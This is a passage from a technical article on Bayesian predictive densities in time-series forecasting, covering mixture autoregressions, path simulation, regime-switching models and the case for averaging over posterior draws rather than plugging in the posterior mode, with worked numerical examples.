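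Andersson and Karlsson (2007), in *Bayesian forecast combination for VAR models*, use this property to forecast US economic growth from many VARs with different additional variables. For each posterior draw, they take the marginal normal density of growth and evaluate it at the observed growth, then average over the draws. Models with higher averages get more weight in the combined forecast.

Some of their weights depend on several horizons jointly, such as the next four quarters. For these weights, the forecaster computes the joint density of all four quarters for each draw before averaging across the draws. Multiplying four averaged densities, one per quarter, would treat the quarters as independent. They are dependent because a shock in the first quarter carries over into the second and because all four quarters share the same unknown parameters.

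### Exact densities for mixture autoregressions

In a mixture autoregressive model, the component can change at every step. Wong and Li, who introduced the model in 2000, used simulation to forecast more than one step ahead. In *Analytic expressions for predictive distributions in mixture autoregressive models*, Boshnakov (2009) showed that the densities of these forecasts are also mixtures and derived them exactly.

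The argument conditions on the choices. Let $k_1, \dots, k_h$ be the components that produce the next $h$ values. Once this sequence is fixed, every step is a linear equation with a normal shock, so $y_{T+h}$ is normal. With components of order one, its mean and variance follow the AR(1) recursion with coefficients that change from step to step:

$$m_j = c_{k_j} + \varphi_{k_j} m_{j-1}, \qquad v_j = \varphi_{k_j}^2 v_{j-1} + \sigma_{k_j}^2.$$

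The choices are independent, so the sequence has probability $\pi_{k_1} \pi_{k_2} \cdots \pi_{k_h}$. Summing over all sequences gives

$$p(y_{T+h} \mid \theta, y_{1:T}) = \sum_{k_1=1}^{g} \cdots \sum_{k_h=1}^{g} \pi_{k_1} \cdots \pi_{k_h}\; N(y_{T+h};\, m_h, v_h),$$

where $m_h$ and $v_h$ depend on the sequence. With $g$ components there are $g^h$ sequences, and the density is a mixture of $g^h$ normal densities.

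The label-switching example has two equally likely components, which Ravagli and Boshnakov use to simulate test data. Component 1 has coefficient −0.5 and shock variance 1, and component 2 has coefficient 1 and shock variance 4. If the last observation is 2, the one-step density is an equal mixture of $N(-1, 1)$ and $N(2, 4)$. Two steps ahead, there are four possible sequences of components, each with probability 1/4.

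| First step | Second step | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | Component 1 | $(-0.5)(-0.5)(2) = 0.5$ | $1 + 0.25 \times 1 = 1.25$ |
| Component 1 | Component 2 | $(1)(-0.5)(2) = -1$ | $4 + 1 \times 1 = 5$ |
| Component 2 | Component 1 | $(-0.5)(1)(2) = -1$ | $1 + 0.25 \times 4 = 2$ |
| Component 2 | Component 2 | $(1)(1)(2) = 2$ | $4 + 1 \times 4 = 8$ |

The second and third rows have the same mean but different variances, because component 1 halves a large first shock at the next step, while a large shock at the second step stays at full size. At $y = 0$ the four densities are 0.323, 0.161, 0.220 and 0.110, and the two-step density is their mean, 0.203.

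A common mistake would be to keep only the first and last rows, as if the series stayed with one component for the whole forecast. This would give a forecast mean of 1.25 instead of 0.125.

Component 2 on its own is a random walk, so its forecast variance grows without limit, but the mixture as a whole is stable. For components of order one, the condition that Ravagli and Boshnakov use reduces to $\sum_k \pi_k \varphi_k^2 < 1$, and here the sum is 0.625. If component 2 is chosen ten times in a row, the forecast variance at horizon 10 is 40, but the probability of that sequence is 1/1,024. A program should therefore not reject a draw merely because one of its components is unstable.

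Ravagli and Boshnakov (2020) extend the two-step result to several series in *Portfolio optimization with mixture vector autoregressive models*. They use it to forecast the return on a portfolio. Because this return is a weighted sum of asset returns, its density is also a mixture of $g^2$ normal densities. Boshnakov's result also covers components with stable distributions, a family that includes the normal and the much heavier-tailed Cauchy. The argument works for these distributions because a sum of independent stable variables with the same tail index is also stable.

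The exact method needs $g^h$ normal densities per draw for $g$ components and $h$ steps, so the amount of computation grows quickly with the horizon. With two components, two steps need four densities and ten steps need 1,024. Three components and ten steps need $3^{10} = 59{,}049$, which makes 590 million densities at every point of the grid with 10,000 posterior draws. Boshnakov documents an R function that computes the parameters of all $g^h$ components up to a chosen horizon in *Exact predictive parameters for multi-step MixAR prediction*. Ravagli and Boshnakov used the exact method to forecast IBM's share price one and two steps ahead, but in the portfolio paper they suggest simulation for longer horizons.

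If only the mean and variance are needed, the work grows linearly with the number of steps. In the example, each step multiplies the mean by 0.25, and multiplies the mean square by 0.625 and then adds 2.5. Starting from a mean of 2 and a mean square of 4, two steps give a mean of 0.125 and a mean square of 5.625, so the variance is 5.61. However, forecasters usually choose a mixture for the shape of its density, which the mean and variance don't determine.

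### Simulating all but the last step

When the exact density is unavailable or too expensive, the forecaster can use the one-step density, which most time-series models give directly:

1. Take a posterior draw $\theta^{(i)}$.
2. Simulate a path $\omega^{(i)} = (y_{T+1}^{(i)}, \dots, y_{T+h-1}^{(i)})$ from the model with those parameters, one step at a time.
3. Evaluate the one-step density of $y_{T+h}$ given the data, the path and $\theta^{(i)}$ at every grid point.
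4. Repeat for all draws and average the resulting curves.

This is unbiased, meaning that its expected height at every $y$ is correct. For a given draw, the expectation over simulated paths is

$$E\big[\,p(y \mid \omega, \theta^{(i)}, y_{1:T}) \mid \theta^{(i)}\,\big] = \int p(y \mid \omega, \theta^{(i)}, y_{1:T})\; p(\omega \mid \theta^{(i)}, y_{1:T})\, d\omega,$$

which is exactly the $h$-step density at the start of this section. The reasoning is the same as for averaging over parameters, except that each term now depends on a posterior draw together with its simulated path.

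In the two-component example, suppose one simulated value of $y_{T+1}$ is −1.3. The one-step density from that value is an equal mixture of $N(0.65, 1)$ and $N(-1.3, 4)$, and its height at zero is 0.242. If another simulated value is 3, the height at zero is 0.097. The average over many paths approaches the exact height, 0.203. The height from a single path has standard deviation 0.090, so the average over 10,000 independent paths has a standard error of about 0.0009.

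One simulated path per draw is enough to estimate the average density over draws. But the curve from a single path is not the draw's own $h$-step density, because it also depends on the shocks along that path. To see how the $h$-step density varies from draw to draw, the forecaster has to simulate many paths for each draw and average the resulting curves.

A forecaster can often simulate less. With three components and a horizon of ten, the forecaster can simulate eight steps and use the exact nine-component density for the last two. Another option is to simulate only the sequence of components, not the values of the series, and compute the normal density for that sequence with the recursion. In the example, each simulated sequence gives one of the four heights 0.323, 0.161, 0.220 and 0.110. Their standard deviation is 0.079, slightly less than the 0.090 from simulating $y_{T+1}$.

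### Simulating all the way

Some models have no usable density even one step ahead. An epidemic simulation may produce case numbers without a formula for their probability. Most stable distributions also lack a simple density formula, although drawing random numbers from them is easy. For such models, the forecaster simulates $y_{T+h}$ as well and keeps the outcomes.

Thompson and Miller simulated forecast paths for autoregressions in 1986. According to Liu (1994), in *Multiperiod Bayesian Forecasts for AR Models*, they drew the shock variance from its posterior, drew the coefficients given that variance, and simulated a path to the horizon. They repeated these steps to get 10,000 paths. Karlsson recommends the same method for VARs.

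Many forecasters simulate all h steps even when a density is available, because the output is convenient. *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria* (2008), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, forecasts GDP growth, inflation and the bank's policy interest rate this way. For each of 1,000 parameter draws, the procedure iterates the model forward with new shocks at each step. It then sorts the 1,000 outcomes at each horizon and computes percentiles. The models are linear with normal shocks, so the paper could also have averaged normal densities.

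Vanegas, Calderón and Rondón (2025), in *Bayesian estimation of a multivariate TAR model*, apply full simulation to threshold autoregressions, whose coefficients switch when another observed variable crosses a cutoff and whose shocks may have heavier tails than the normal distribution. The one-step density is available, so a forecaster who wants a density curve could stop the simulation one step early and evaluate that density.

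Their procedure also needs future values of the switching variable and any other explanatory variables. Vanegas and colleagues tell users to forecast these beforehand if they are unknown. Using one forecast path for all draws would leave out the uncertainty about these variables. *Bayesian Multiperiod Forecasts for ARX Models* (Liu, 1995) avoids this by sampling a new set of future explanatory values for every path.

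### One draw for the whole path

In all these simulations, a path must use the same parameter draw from beginning to end. Only the shocks are redrawn at each step, because each period has its own. The model treats the parameters as fixed numbers that the forecaster doesn't know, so if $\varphi$ is 0.9 in one quarter, it is 0.9 in every quarter.

Suppose $\varphi$ is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, each with posterior probability 1/3. The correct mean two steps ahead is $E[\varphi^2]\, y_T = 0.517\, y_T$, where 0.517 is the average of 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81. If a program draws $\varphi$ again, independently, for the second step, the mean becomes $(E[\varphi])^2\, y_T = 0.49\, y_T$. The two coefficients differ by the variance of $\varphi$. The table shows both versions for a last observation of 4 and shock variance 1.

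| | Mean, $h=2$ | Variance, $h=2$ | Mean, $h=10$ | Variance, $h=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One $\varphi$ per path | 2.07 | 2.36 | 0.50 | 3.04 |
| New $\varphi$ at each step | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.11 | 2.08 |

Redrawing $\varphi$ within a path makes the forecast too narrow because high and low values partly cancel. With one value per path, persistence stays high on some paths and low on others.

The same problem arises when engineers use Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, to learn how a system moves from one state to the next. The unknown function plays the role of the parameter, and a common shortcut treats its values at successive steps as independent. *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Hewing, Arcari and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the effect with simple one-variable systems and 20,000 simulated paths. One system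 multiplies the current state by 0.95, then adds an unknown constant offset and noise. In another, the multiplier itself has an unknown offset. In both, redrawing the unknown offset at each step gave a much smaller spread than holding it fixed. The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) also warns that the independence assumption can badly distort the estimated uncertainty along the path.

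After 20 steps, a fixed offset contributes its variance times $\big((1-0.95^{20})/0.05\big)^2 \approx 165$ to the forecast variance. Offsets redrawn independently at each step contribute only $(1-0.95^{40})/(1-0.95^2) \approx 8.9$ times the same variance, so redrawing makes the forecast too narrow. If the multiplier were −0.95, redrawing would make the forecast too wide, because the effects of a fixed offset would nearly cancel from one step to the next.

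The only correct way to redraw parameters along a path is to update the posterior with each simulated value first. In the three-value example, suppose the simulated $y_{T+1}$ is 4. That value is much more likely under $\varphi = 0.9$ than under $\varphi = 0.5$, so by Bayes' theorem the probability of 0.9 rises from 0.33 to 0.60. Drawing $\varphi$ for the second step from these updated probabilities gives paths with the same distribution as keeping the original draw. Hewing and colleagues use this method for Gaussian processes because drawing a whole function at once is usually possible only approximately. For a model with a finite list of parameters, keeping the original draw is simpler.

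The rule allows a new choice of component at each step of the mixture model. The model itself specifies that the coefficient switches at random between −0.5 and 1, so the choice of component is a future shock. The list of components stays fixed along the path, as do their coefficients, variances and probabilities.

### Hidden regimes and volatilities

Some models also contain unobserved quantities that change over time. In a Markov-switching autoregression, the economy is in one of $K$ regimes, such as expansion or recession, and the probability of each regime next period depends on the current one. A forecast then needs a starting regime as well as parameters, and the data don't reveal that regime with certainty.

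*Optimal Regime-Switching Density Forecasts* (Moramarco, 2021) uses such a model for US GDP growth. The regime determines the intercept and the shock variance, while the autoregressive coefficients are the same in all regimes. The MCMC sampler draws the regimes for the whole sample along with the parameters, so each draw includes a current regime $S_T^{(i)}$. For each draw, Moramarco simulates the next regime from the draw's transition probabilities, then growth from the normal density for that regime.

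For a density one step ahead, the forecaster can sum over the next regime instead of simulating it:

$$p(y \mid \theta^{(i)}, S_T^{(i)}, y_{1:T}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\big(S_{T+1} = k \mid S_T^{(i)}, \theta^{(i)}\big)\; p\big(y \mid S_{T+1} = k, \theta^{(i)}, y_{1:T}\big).$$

Suppose a draw has an expansion regime with intercept 0.6 and standard deviation 0.5, and a recession regime with intercept −0.6 and standard deviation 1. Expansions continue with probability 0.95 and recessions with probability 0.75. If growth was zero last quarter, the probability of negative growth next quarter is 0.15 if the economy is now in expansion and 0.57 if it is in recession. If all the draws had these parameters, with the economy now in recession in 30 percent of them and in expansion in the rest, the averaged probability of negative growth would be 0.27.

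The current regime and the parameters must come from the same draw. They are usually dependent, because a parameter value that makes recessions mild also makes it easier to read recent data as a recession. Labels can also switch between draws, so regime 1 may be the recession in one draw and the expansion in another.

For horizons above one, there are $K^h$ regime sequences, as in the mixture autoregression, but each sequence's weight is now a product of transition probabilities. The forecaster can again simulate only the regimes. Given a regime sequence, the series is linear with normal shocks, so the recursion for the mean and variance applies, with the intercept and shock variance changing at each step.

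Stochastic volatility models are similar, except that the hidden quantity is continuous. The logarithm of the shock variance usually follows an autoregression of its own. bsvars' *Bayesian Forecasting with Large Vector Autoregressions* (2026), the manual of an R package, offers this as an option for a volatility that all series in the model share. Each posterior draw includes the current log variance, $x_T^{(i)}$, and the forecaster simulates it forward to $x_{T+h}^{(i)}$. For an AR(1) with normal shocks and volatility that moves independently of them, the density given this simulated volatility path is normal with mean $\varphi^h y_T$ and variance

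$$\sum_{j=0}^{h-1} \varphi^{2j} \exp\big(x_{T+h-j}\big).$$

The average of these normal densities over the draws and their volatility paths has heavier tails than a normal density, because volatility is higher on some paths than on others.

### Approximations without simulation

Liu's 1994 method gives an approximate formula for the forecast density, which could be more useful than simulation when computers were slower. It replaces the autoregressive coefficients with their posterior means. The remaining unknowns are the regression coefficients and the shock variance, which can be integrated out exactly under a standard prior. The result is a Student t density at any horizon.

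Liu compared the formula with 10,000 simulated paths at horizons of up to 12 steps. The test series were simulated autoregressions with 50, 100 or 300 observations, US unemployment and US gross national product. The two methods agreed closely at short horizons, and the differences almost vanished with 300 observations. The formula's variance was usually a little too small, as expected, because it ignores uncertainty about the autoregressive coefficients. The formula also gave a symmetric density when the simulated one was skewed, most visibly for a random walk with 50 observations.

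Liu's 1995 method restores part of the missing uncertainty. It draws the autoregressive and regression coefficients from their posterior, integrates out the remaining parameters exactly for each draw, and averages the resulting t densities. For the stationary series, 100 densities gave percentiles with standard errors of about 0.01 to 0.02, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 from 10,000 simulated paths. For a random walk with 50 observations, about 400 densities were as precise as the 10,000 paths.

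The same article tests the shortcut of using a single t density at the posterior mean of the coefficients. For a stationary series with 100 observations, the shortcut gave a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of −0.99 to 3.21 six steps ahead, almost the same as the −0.98 to 3.23 from simulated paths. For the random walk with 50 observations, the shortcut's range four steps ahead was 168.0 to 175.2, about 9 percent narrower than the simulated range of 167.6 to 175.5.

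## Why average instead of using the posterior mode

A forecast from the posterior mode needs one optimisation and one density, whereas an average needs thousands of draws and a density for each. The extra work isn't always worthwhile, as Liu's results for a stationary series show. The main argument for averaging comes from a theorem that John Aitchison published in 1975. *Variational Prediction* (2023) credits him with the distinction between "estimative" forecasts, which use a point estimate of the parameters, and "predictive" ones, which average over them.

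### Aitchison's argument

Write $p_\theta(y)$ for the conditional predictive density at a parameter value $\theta$ and $\bar p(y)$ for the posterior predictive density. A forecaster has to choose one density $q$. If the true parameter value were $\theta$, the expected loss in log score from using $q$ would be the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, q)$. Since $\theta$ is unknown, the forecaster averages this loss over the posterior:

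$$R(q) = \int \text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, q)\; p(\theta \mid y_{1:T})\, d\theta.$$

The divergence contains the logarithm of $p_\theta/q$. Multiplying and dividing by $\bar p$ splits it in two:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{q(y)} = \log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{\bar p(y)} + \log\frac{\bar p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The second logarithm doesn't contain $\theta$, so the forecaster can integrate over $\theta$ first. This turns $p_\theta(y)$ into $\bar p(y)$, and what remains is the divergence of $q$ from $\bar p$:

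$$R(q) = \int \text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, \bar p)\; p(\theta \mid y_{1:T})\, d\theta \;+\; \text{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, q).$$

The first term is the loss from not knowing $\theta$, and no choice of $q$ can reduce it. The second term is zero when $q = \bar p$ and positive otherwise, so the posterior predictive density is the best choice.

For example, with three equally likely values of $\varphi$ (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), a last observation of 4 and a shock variance of 1, the first term is 0.177. Using the plug-in density at $\varphi = 0.7$ adds 0.036, for a total of 0.213. This total is the average of the divergences of $N(2.8, 1)$ from the three conditional densities, which are 0.32, 0 and 0.32.

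*Bayes Extended Estimators for Curved Exponential Families* (2019) points out that the optimum is over all probability densities, not just those in the model. This matters because $\bar p$ usually lies outside the model. George, Liang and Xu (2006), in *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss*, note that for a normal mean with known variance, no point estimate gives a plug-in density equal to $\bar p$ unless the prior puts all its weight on one value.

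The theorem treats the true $\theta$ as a draw from the posterior, so it holds only for a forecaster who accepts both the model and the prior. It also concerns expected scores. In the example, the plug-in density is higher than the averaged density for outcomes between about 1.75 and 3.85, a range to which the averaged density gives a probability of just over 60 percent. The plug-in density therefore scores better most of the time, but in expectation it loses more on the other outcomes than it gains in this range. Someone comparing the two forecasts on a handful of outcomes could easily pick the wrong one.

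### Reversing the divergence

The result depends on the order of the two densities in the divergence. If the forecaster minimises the posterior mean of $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$ instead, the best $q$ is proportional to $\exp\left(E[\log p_\theta(y) \mid y_{1:T}]\right)$, the geometric mean of the conditional densities. If those densities are normal with the same variance, $q$ is also normal with that variance. *On predictive density estimation with additional information* (Marchand and Sadeghkhani, 2017) shows that the best density under this loss is always a plug-in density when the model is an exponential family. For a normal mean, the plug-in value is the posterior mean, which need not be the posterior mode.

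Their formulas also cover losses between the ordinary and reverse divergences, such as Hellinger loss, which treats the two densities symmetrically. With five observations of variance 1 and a flat prior on the mean, the best forecast has variance 1.2 under the ordinary divergence, 1.1 under Hellinger loss, and 1.0 under the reverse divergence.

For forecasting, the ordinary divergence is easier to justify than the reverse, because a forecaster's long-run log score is the average of $\log q$ under the true density. The reverse divergence weights errors by the forecast density, so it penalises a forecast heavily for covering values that rarely occur but only lightly for giving low density to values that do occur.

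### A weaker result from Jensen's inequality

Another inequality also favours averaging and is easy to confuse with Aitchison's theorem. Because minus the logarithm is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N p(y \mid \theta^{(i)}, y_{1:T})\right) \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \left(-\log p(y \mid \theta^{(i)}, y_{1:T})\right).$$

The log score of the averaged density is never worse than the average log score of the individual draws' densities. This holds for every outcome, model and prior, even if the draws come from the wrong distribution.

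But it doesn't imply that the average beats the mode. If the outcome is 3, the three densities have log scores of 1.419, 0.939 and 1.099, with a mean of 1.152. The averaged density scores 1.133, slightly better than the mean but worse than the 0.939 at $\varphi = 0.7$.

The mean score of the draws is easy to beat, because a random draw is usually a worse guess than the mode. Suppose the data are $n$ independent normal observations with variance 1, and the prior on their mean is flat. A forecast of the next observation from one random posterior draw then has an expected divergence of $1/n$, twice that of a forecast from the mode.

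### How much averaging gains

The same normal model shows how much averaging improves on the mode. With true mean $\mu$ and sample mean $\bar x$, the posterior for the mean is $N(\bar x, 1/n)$. Its mode is $\bar x$, so the plug-in density is $N(\bar x, 1)$. The posterior predictive density is $N(\bar x, 1 + 1/n)$. The divergence of a forecast $N(\bar x, v)$ from the truth is

$$\text{KL}\big(N(\mu, 1) \,\|\, N(\bar x, v)\big) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\log v + \frac{1 + (\bar x - \mu)^2}{v} - 1\right).$$

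Over repeated samples, $(\bar x - \mu)^2$ averages $1/n$. The expected divergence, or risk, is therefore $1/(2n)$ for the plug-in density, where $v = 1$, and $\frac{1}{2}\log(1 + 1/n)$ for the posterior predictive density, where $v = 1 + 1/n$.

| Observations $n$ | Risk of plug-in density | Risk of posterior predictive density | Observations the plug-in needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.3466 | 1.44 |
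| 5 | 0.1000 | 0.0912 | 5.48 |
| 20 | 0.0250 | 0.0244 | 20.50 |
| 100 | 0.00500 | 0.00498 | 100.50 |

The posterior predictive density has the lower risk at every true value of $\mu$, not just on average over a prior. George and colleagues credit this result to Aitchison too. Kuboki's intuitive explanation is that the plug-in method treats the estimate as the truth, so it can seriously understate the spread of future values.

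The gain in the last column is small. In this model, averaging is worth about half an observation at any sample size. *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2007) shows that the pattern is general. With $p$ parameters and a smooth positive prior, the leading term of the risk is $p/(2n)$ for both plug-in and Bayesian predictive densities, so they differ only in terms that shrink faster. Averaging therefore makes no practical difference for a model with few parameters and hundreds of observations.

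Sample size alone doesn't settle the matter, though. Let $r$ be the variance that comes from unknown parameters divided by the variance that comes from future shocks. When both sources are normal, the gain from averaging is

$$\frac{1}{2}\big(r - \log(1 + r)\big) \approx \frac{r^2}{4} \quad \text{for small } r.$$

For a normal mean, $r$ is $1/n$, and in a linear regression with $p$ coefficients it averages $p/n$ over the observed values of the predictors. A regression with ten coefficients and 50 observations therefore has the same average $r$ as a normal mean estimated from five observations. In an AR(1), $r$ also grows with the square of the last observation's distance from the mean. In the three-value example, $r$ is 0.43 and the formula gives 0.036, as before. Averaging matters most when the series is short, the model is large or the forecast starts from an unusual value.

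### The mode depends on how the model is written

So far the plug-in estimate has been the sample mean, which is a natural choice. The posterior mode can be a much less natural one because it depends on how the forecaster parameterizes the model.

Suppose a series has mean zero and its variance $v$ has an inverse-gamma(3, 4) posterior, which is proportional to $v^{-4} e^{-4/v}$ and peaks at $v = 1$. Many programs work instead with the precision, $\tau = 1/v$. Changing variables multiplies the density by $1/\tau^2$, because equal steps in $\tau$ correspond to unequal steps in $v$, and gives a gamma density proportional to $\tau^2 e^{-4\tau}$. This density peaks at $\tau = 0.5$, or $v = 2$. The same posterior, written as a density for $\log v$, peaks at $v = 4/3$.

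Averaging avoids this problem because each draw of $v$ corresponds to exactly one draw of $\tau$, which implies the same forecast density. The average density is therefore the same whether we use $v$ or $\tau$. Here it is a Student t density with 6 degrees of freedom and variance 2.

| Forecast | Probability of an outcome beyond ±3 | Expected loss in log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mode of the variance, $N(0, 1)$ | 0.003 | 0.183 |
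| Mode of the precision, $N(0, 2)$ | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| Posterior predictive density | 0.041 | 0 |

The expected loss, measured relative to the posterior predictive density, is six times as large for the mode of the variance $v$ as for the mode of the precision $\tau$, although the data and the beliefs are the same. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the same whether we use the variance or the precision, because the likelihood is a density for the data and doesn't change when the parameters are rewritten. The posterior mean does depend on which one we use, since the mean of $v$ is 2 but the mean of $\tau$ is 0.75, which implies a variance of 1.33.

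Ravagli and Boshnakov put their priors on the precisions of a mixture autoregression but report its standard deviations. Converting the posterior mode of the precisions to standard deviations would not give the posterior mode of the standard deviations.

### Several peaks and one-at-a-time modes

A posterior can have more than one peak, and the highest may contain little of the probability. Suppose the posterior for $\varphi$ in an AR(1) has a narrow peak at 0.2 with standard deviation 0.02 and a wide one at 0.7 with standard deviation 0.1. The narrow peak has 20 percent of the probability but is taller, so the mode is 0.2. If the last observation is 4 and the shock variance is 1, the probability of an outcome above 2 is 0.12 under the plug-in density and 0.64 under the posterior predictive density.

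Ravagli and Boshnakov modelled daily changes in IBM's share price and found that the posteriors of some autoregressive coefficients had several peaks. Optimisers can also miss the highest peak. Wong and Li had fitted a mixture of three components of order one to the same series. Ravagli and Boshnakov ran the EM algorithm, a standard way to maximise the likelihood of a mixture, from several starting points and found that raising the order of one component to four would have fitted better.

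Peaks that differ only in the numbering of the components are harmless here, since they all imply the same forecast.

If a forecaster finds each parameter's mode separately, from a histogram of its draws, the resulting values need not be a joint mode, or even a plausible combination. For example, Ravagli and Boshnakov fitted a two-component mixture to the logarithm of the yearly number of lynx trapped in Canada, and listed the highest-density value of each parameter alongside the maximum-likelihood estimates. Together, the maximum-likelihood estimates imply a long-run mean log count of 6.9, or about 950 lynx, while the highest-density values imply one of about 51, or more than $10^{22}$ lynx.

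Each value is reasonable alone, but a high intercept in this model has to be paired with lower coefficients, and using separate modes doesn't account for that. The error matters even one step ahead. If the last two observations were both at the maximum-likelihood mean of 6.9, the separate modes would give a forecast of 8.0, or about three times as many lynx. Ravagli and Boshnakov don't forecast from these values. They recommend averaging over all the draws instead of using the peak, and each draw contains parameter values that belong together.

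### A comparison on heart-attack patients

Ravagli and Boshnakov also compared their averaged density for the IBM series with a plug-in density. The two had similar shapes, and the averaged density was higher at the values that occurred one and two days later. This is weak evidence because it covers only two outcomes and because the plug-in density used Wong and Li's parameter estimates, so the two forecasts came from different models.

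In a much larger comparison, *Progression to the mean* (Sadatsafavi and Riley, 2026) predicted the probability that a patient would die within 30 days of a heart attack. This is the probability of a yes-or-no outcome rather than a density for a time series, but the principle is the same. The posterior predictive probability is the posterior mean of the probability of death, and the plug-in prediction is that probability calculated at the posterior mode of the coefficients.

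They used records of 40,830 patients from the GUSTO-I clinical trial, of whom 2,851 died. They fitted a logistic regression with seven predictors to 250, 500 or 1,000 patients and tested it on the rest, repeating this 500 times for each sample size. They approximated the posterior by a normal distribution and computed the average by numerical integration instead of MCMC.

Sadatsafavi and Riley's main measure was net benefit, the value of treating everyone whose predicted risk reaches a threshold. Treating a patient who would otherwise have died adds 1, and with a threshold of 2 percent, treating a patient unnecessarily subtracts 1/49. They subtracted the net benefit of the better simple policy, treating everyone or no one, and divided by the death rate. The table gives the results at the 2 percent threshold for a flat prior and for the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that pulls predictions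 mildly towards 50 percent.

| Prior | Patients | Plug-in | Posterior mean | Patients the plug-in needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 250 | −0.019 | 0.022 | 520 |
| Flat | 500 | 0.019 | 0.032 | 836 |
| Flat | 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.038 | 1,392 |
| Jeffreys | 250 | 0.014 | 0.021 | 327 |
| Jeffreys | 500 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 563 |
| Jeffreys | 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.038 | 1,132 |

Averaging helped far more here than half an extra observation would have. There were only about 17 deaths among 250 patients, so the coefficients were very uncertain. Because the logistic regression curve is S-shaped, averaging also changes the central prediction as well as the spread. Under the Jeffreys prior, it raised one patient's predicted risk from 3.6 to 4.0 percent, which could change a decision if doctors treat at 4 percent.

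The prior also mattered. At a threshold of 10 percent with 250 patients, the plug-in prediction under the Jeffreys prior had a higher net benefit (0.305) than the posterior mean under the flat prior (0.298). In small samples under the flat prior, averaging also gave a larger mean squared error than the plug-in prediction.

The second half of the study used artificial data, with 81 combinations of model size, outcome frequency and sample size. Averaging again helped at low thresholds. With 2.5 events per predictor and the Jeffreys prior, it helped as much as 56 percent more data would have at the lowest threshold, and 14.5 percent more at the middle one. But at the highest threshold, the posterior mean did worse than the plug-in for all four priors and all sample sizes. With the same prior and events per predictor as above, net benefit was 0.081 for the posterior mean and 0.090 for the plug-in.

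In decision theory, treating when the posterior mean reaches the threshold maximises expected net benefit under certain conditions. This loss could occur because the study didn't meet them. The true coefficients came from a distribution that matched none of the four priors, and in two thirds of the combinations the fitted model had a different number of predictors from the true one. The study doesn't separate the effects of these two mismatches.

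### When the prior is poor

The prior alone can reverse the result. Suppose a forecaster has one observation with variance 1, and the prior for its mean is $N(0, 1/9)$. The posterior then has variance 0.1, and its mode is 0.1 times the observation. If the true mean is zero, the mode is usually very close to it, and the plug-in density has risk 0.0050. The posterior predictive density has risk 0.0067 because it adds 0.1 to the variance to allow for an error that is much smaller. When the risk is averaged over true means drawn from the prior, the posterior predictive density still has the lower risk.

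The loss is small for one mean but adds up over thousands. *Adaptive Bayesian Predictive Inference for Sparse High-dimensional Regression* (Ročková, 2024) studies many normal observations, each with its own mean, when nearly all the means are zero. A common prior for this problem is the Laplace density, proportional to $e^{-\lambda|\theta|}$. The posterior mode under this prior is the LASSO estimate, which sets many of the means exactly to zero. With $\lambda$ chosen well, its squared error is close to the best achievable rate. For normal densities with known variance, the divergence of a plug-in density is proportional to the squared error, so the plug-in density also comes close to the best rate.

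Ročková proves that the risk of the posterior predictive density under the same prior grows faster than necessary as the number of means increases. The posterior keeps some spread around zero for every mean, and making $\lambda$ large enough to remove that spread would shrink the few large means too much. The result is about growth rates, so it doesn't show how many means are needed before using the mode gives lower risk.

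The theorem still holds here, because the Laplace prior gives zero probability to a mean of exactly zero and so rules out the truth. Ročková keeps the averaging and changes the prior. A spike-and-slab prior, which gives each mean some probability of being exactly or nearly zero, yields a posterior predictive density with the best achievable rate, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many means are zero.

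George and colleagues describe Komaki's result that, for three or more normal means, a prior favouring values near the origin gives a posterior predictive density with lower risk than a flat prior does, whatever the true means are.

### The cost of the average

An average over $N$ draws takes about $N$ times as long to evaluate as a plug-in density. Chan, Papaioannou and Straub (2023), in *Bayesian improved cross entropy method with categorical mixture models*, chose the mode for this reason. They estimate the probability that networks such as power grids fail, using importance sampling from a mixture that they refit at every iteration. If the mixture has $K$ components, averaging over $N$ posterior draws gives one with $NK$ components, and $N$ is often in the thousands. The EM algorithm also finds the mode directly, without MCMC.

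Chan and colleagues say that simulating from the average also takes $N$ times as much computation, but this seems too pessimistic. A program can pick one posterior draw at random and simulate from its $K$ components alone. Evaluating the density does take $N$ times as much computation, and importance sampling requires this evaluation for its weights.

Most forecasters evaluate a density far less often, and with normal densities the computing time is negligible. It becomes a serious problem when each draw's density is slow to evaluate, as with the exact density of a mixture autoregression many steps ahead, or when a system has to produce forecasts continuously.

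Several methods keep most of the benefit of averaging with less computation. *Predictive densities for multivariate normal models based on extended models* (Okudo and Komaki, 2022) uses a single normal density but widens it by the posterior variance of the mean. Of all normal densities, this one has the lowest posterior-expected divergence, and under a flat prior it is exactly the posterior predictive density. In the example with three values of $\varphi$, it is $N(2.8, 1.43)$. Its expected loss relative to the averaged density is 0.0004, compared with 0.036 for the plug-in density. A single normal density would do much worse where the forecast has two separate peaks, as it can in a mixture autoregression.

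For logistic regression, Sadatsafavi and Riley tested a formula by MacKay. If the log-odds have posterior mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the formula divides $m$ by $\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}$ and converts the result to a probability. The formula is evaluated once per patient, and its predictions performed almost as well as those from numerical integration.

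## What averaging changes as the horizon grows

Averaging mainly widens the forecast one step ahead. At longer horizons it can also shift the centre and thicken the tails, and in some models it makes the forecast variance infinite.

### The three draws at longer horizons

The table uses the earlier three-draw AR(1) example, in which the last observation is 4, the shock variance is 1 and φ is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. It splits the variance of the averaged density into its two parts and compares the total with the variance of the plug-in density at φ = 0.7.

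| Horizon | Mean of the draws' variances | Variance of the draws' means | Total | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 0.84 | 2.36 | 1.49 |
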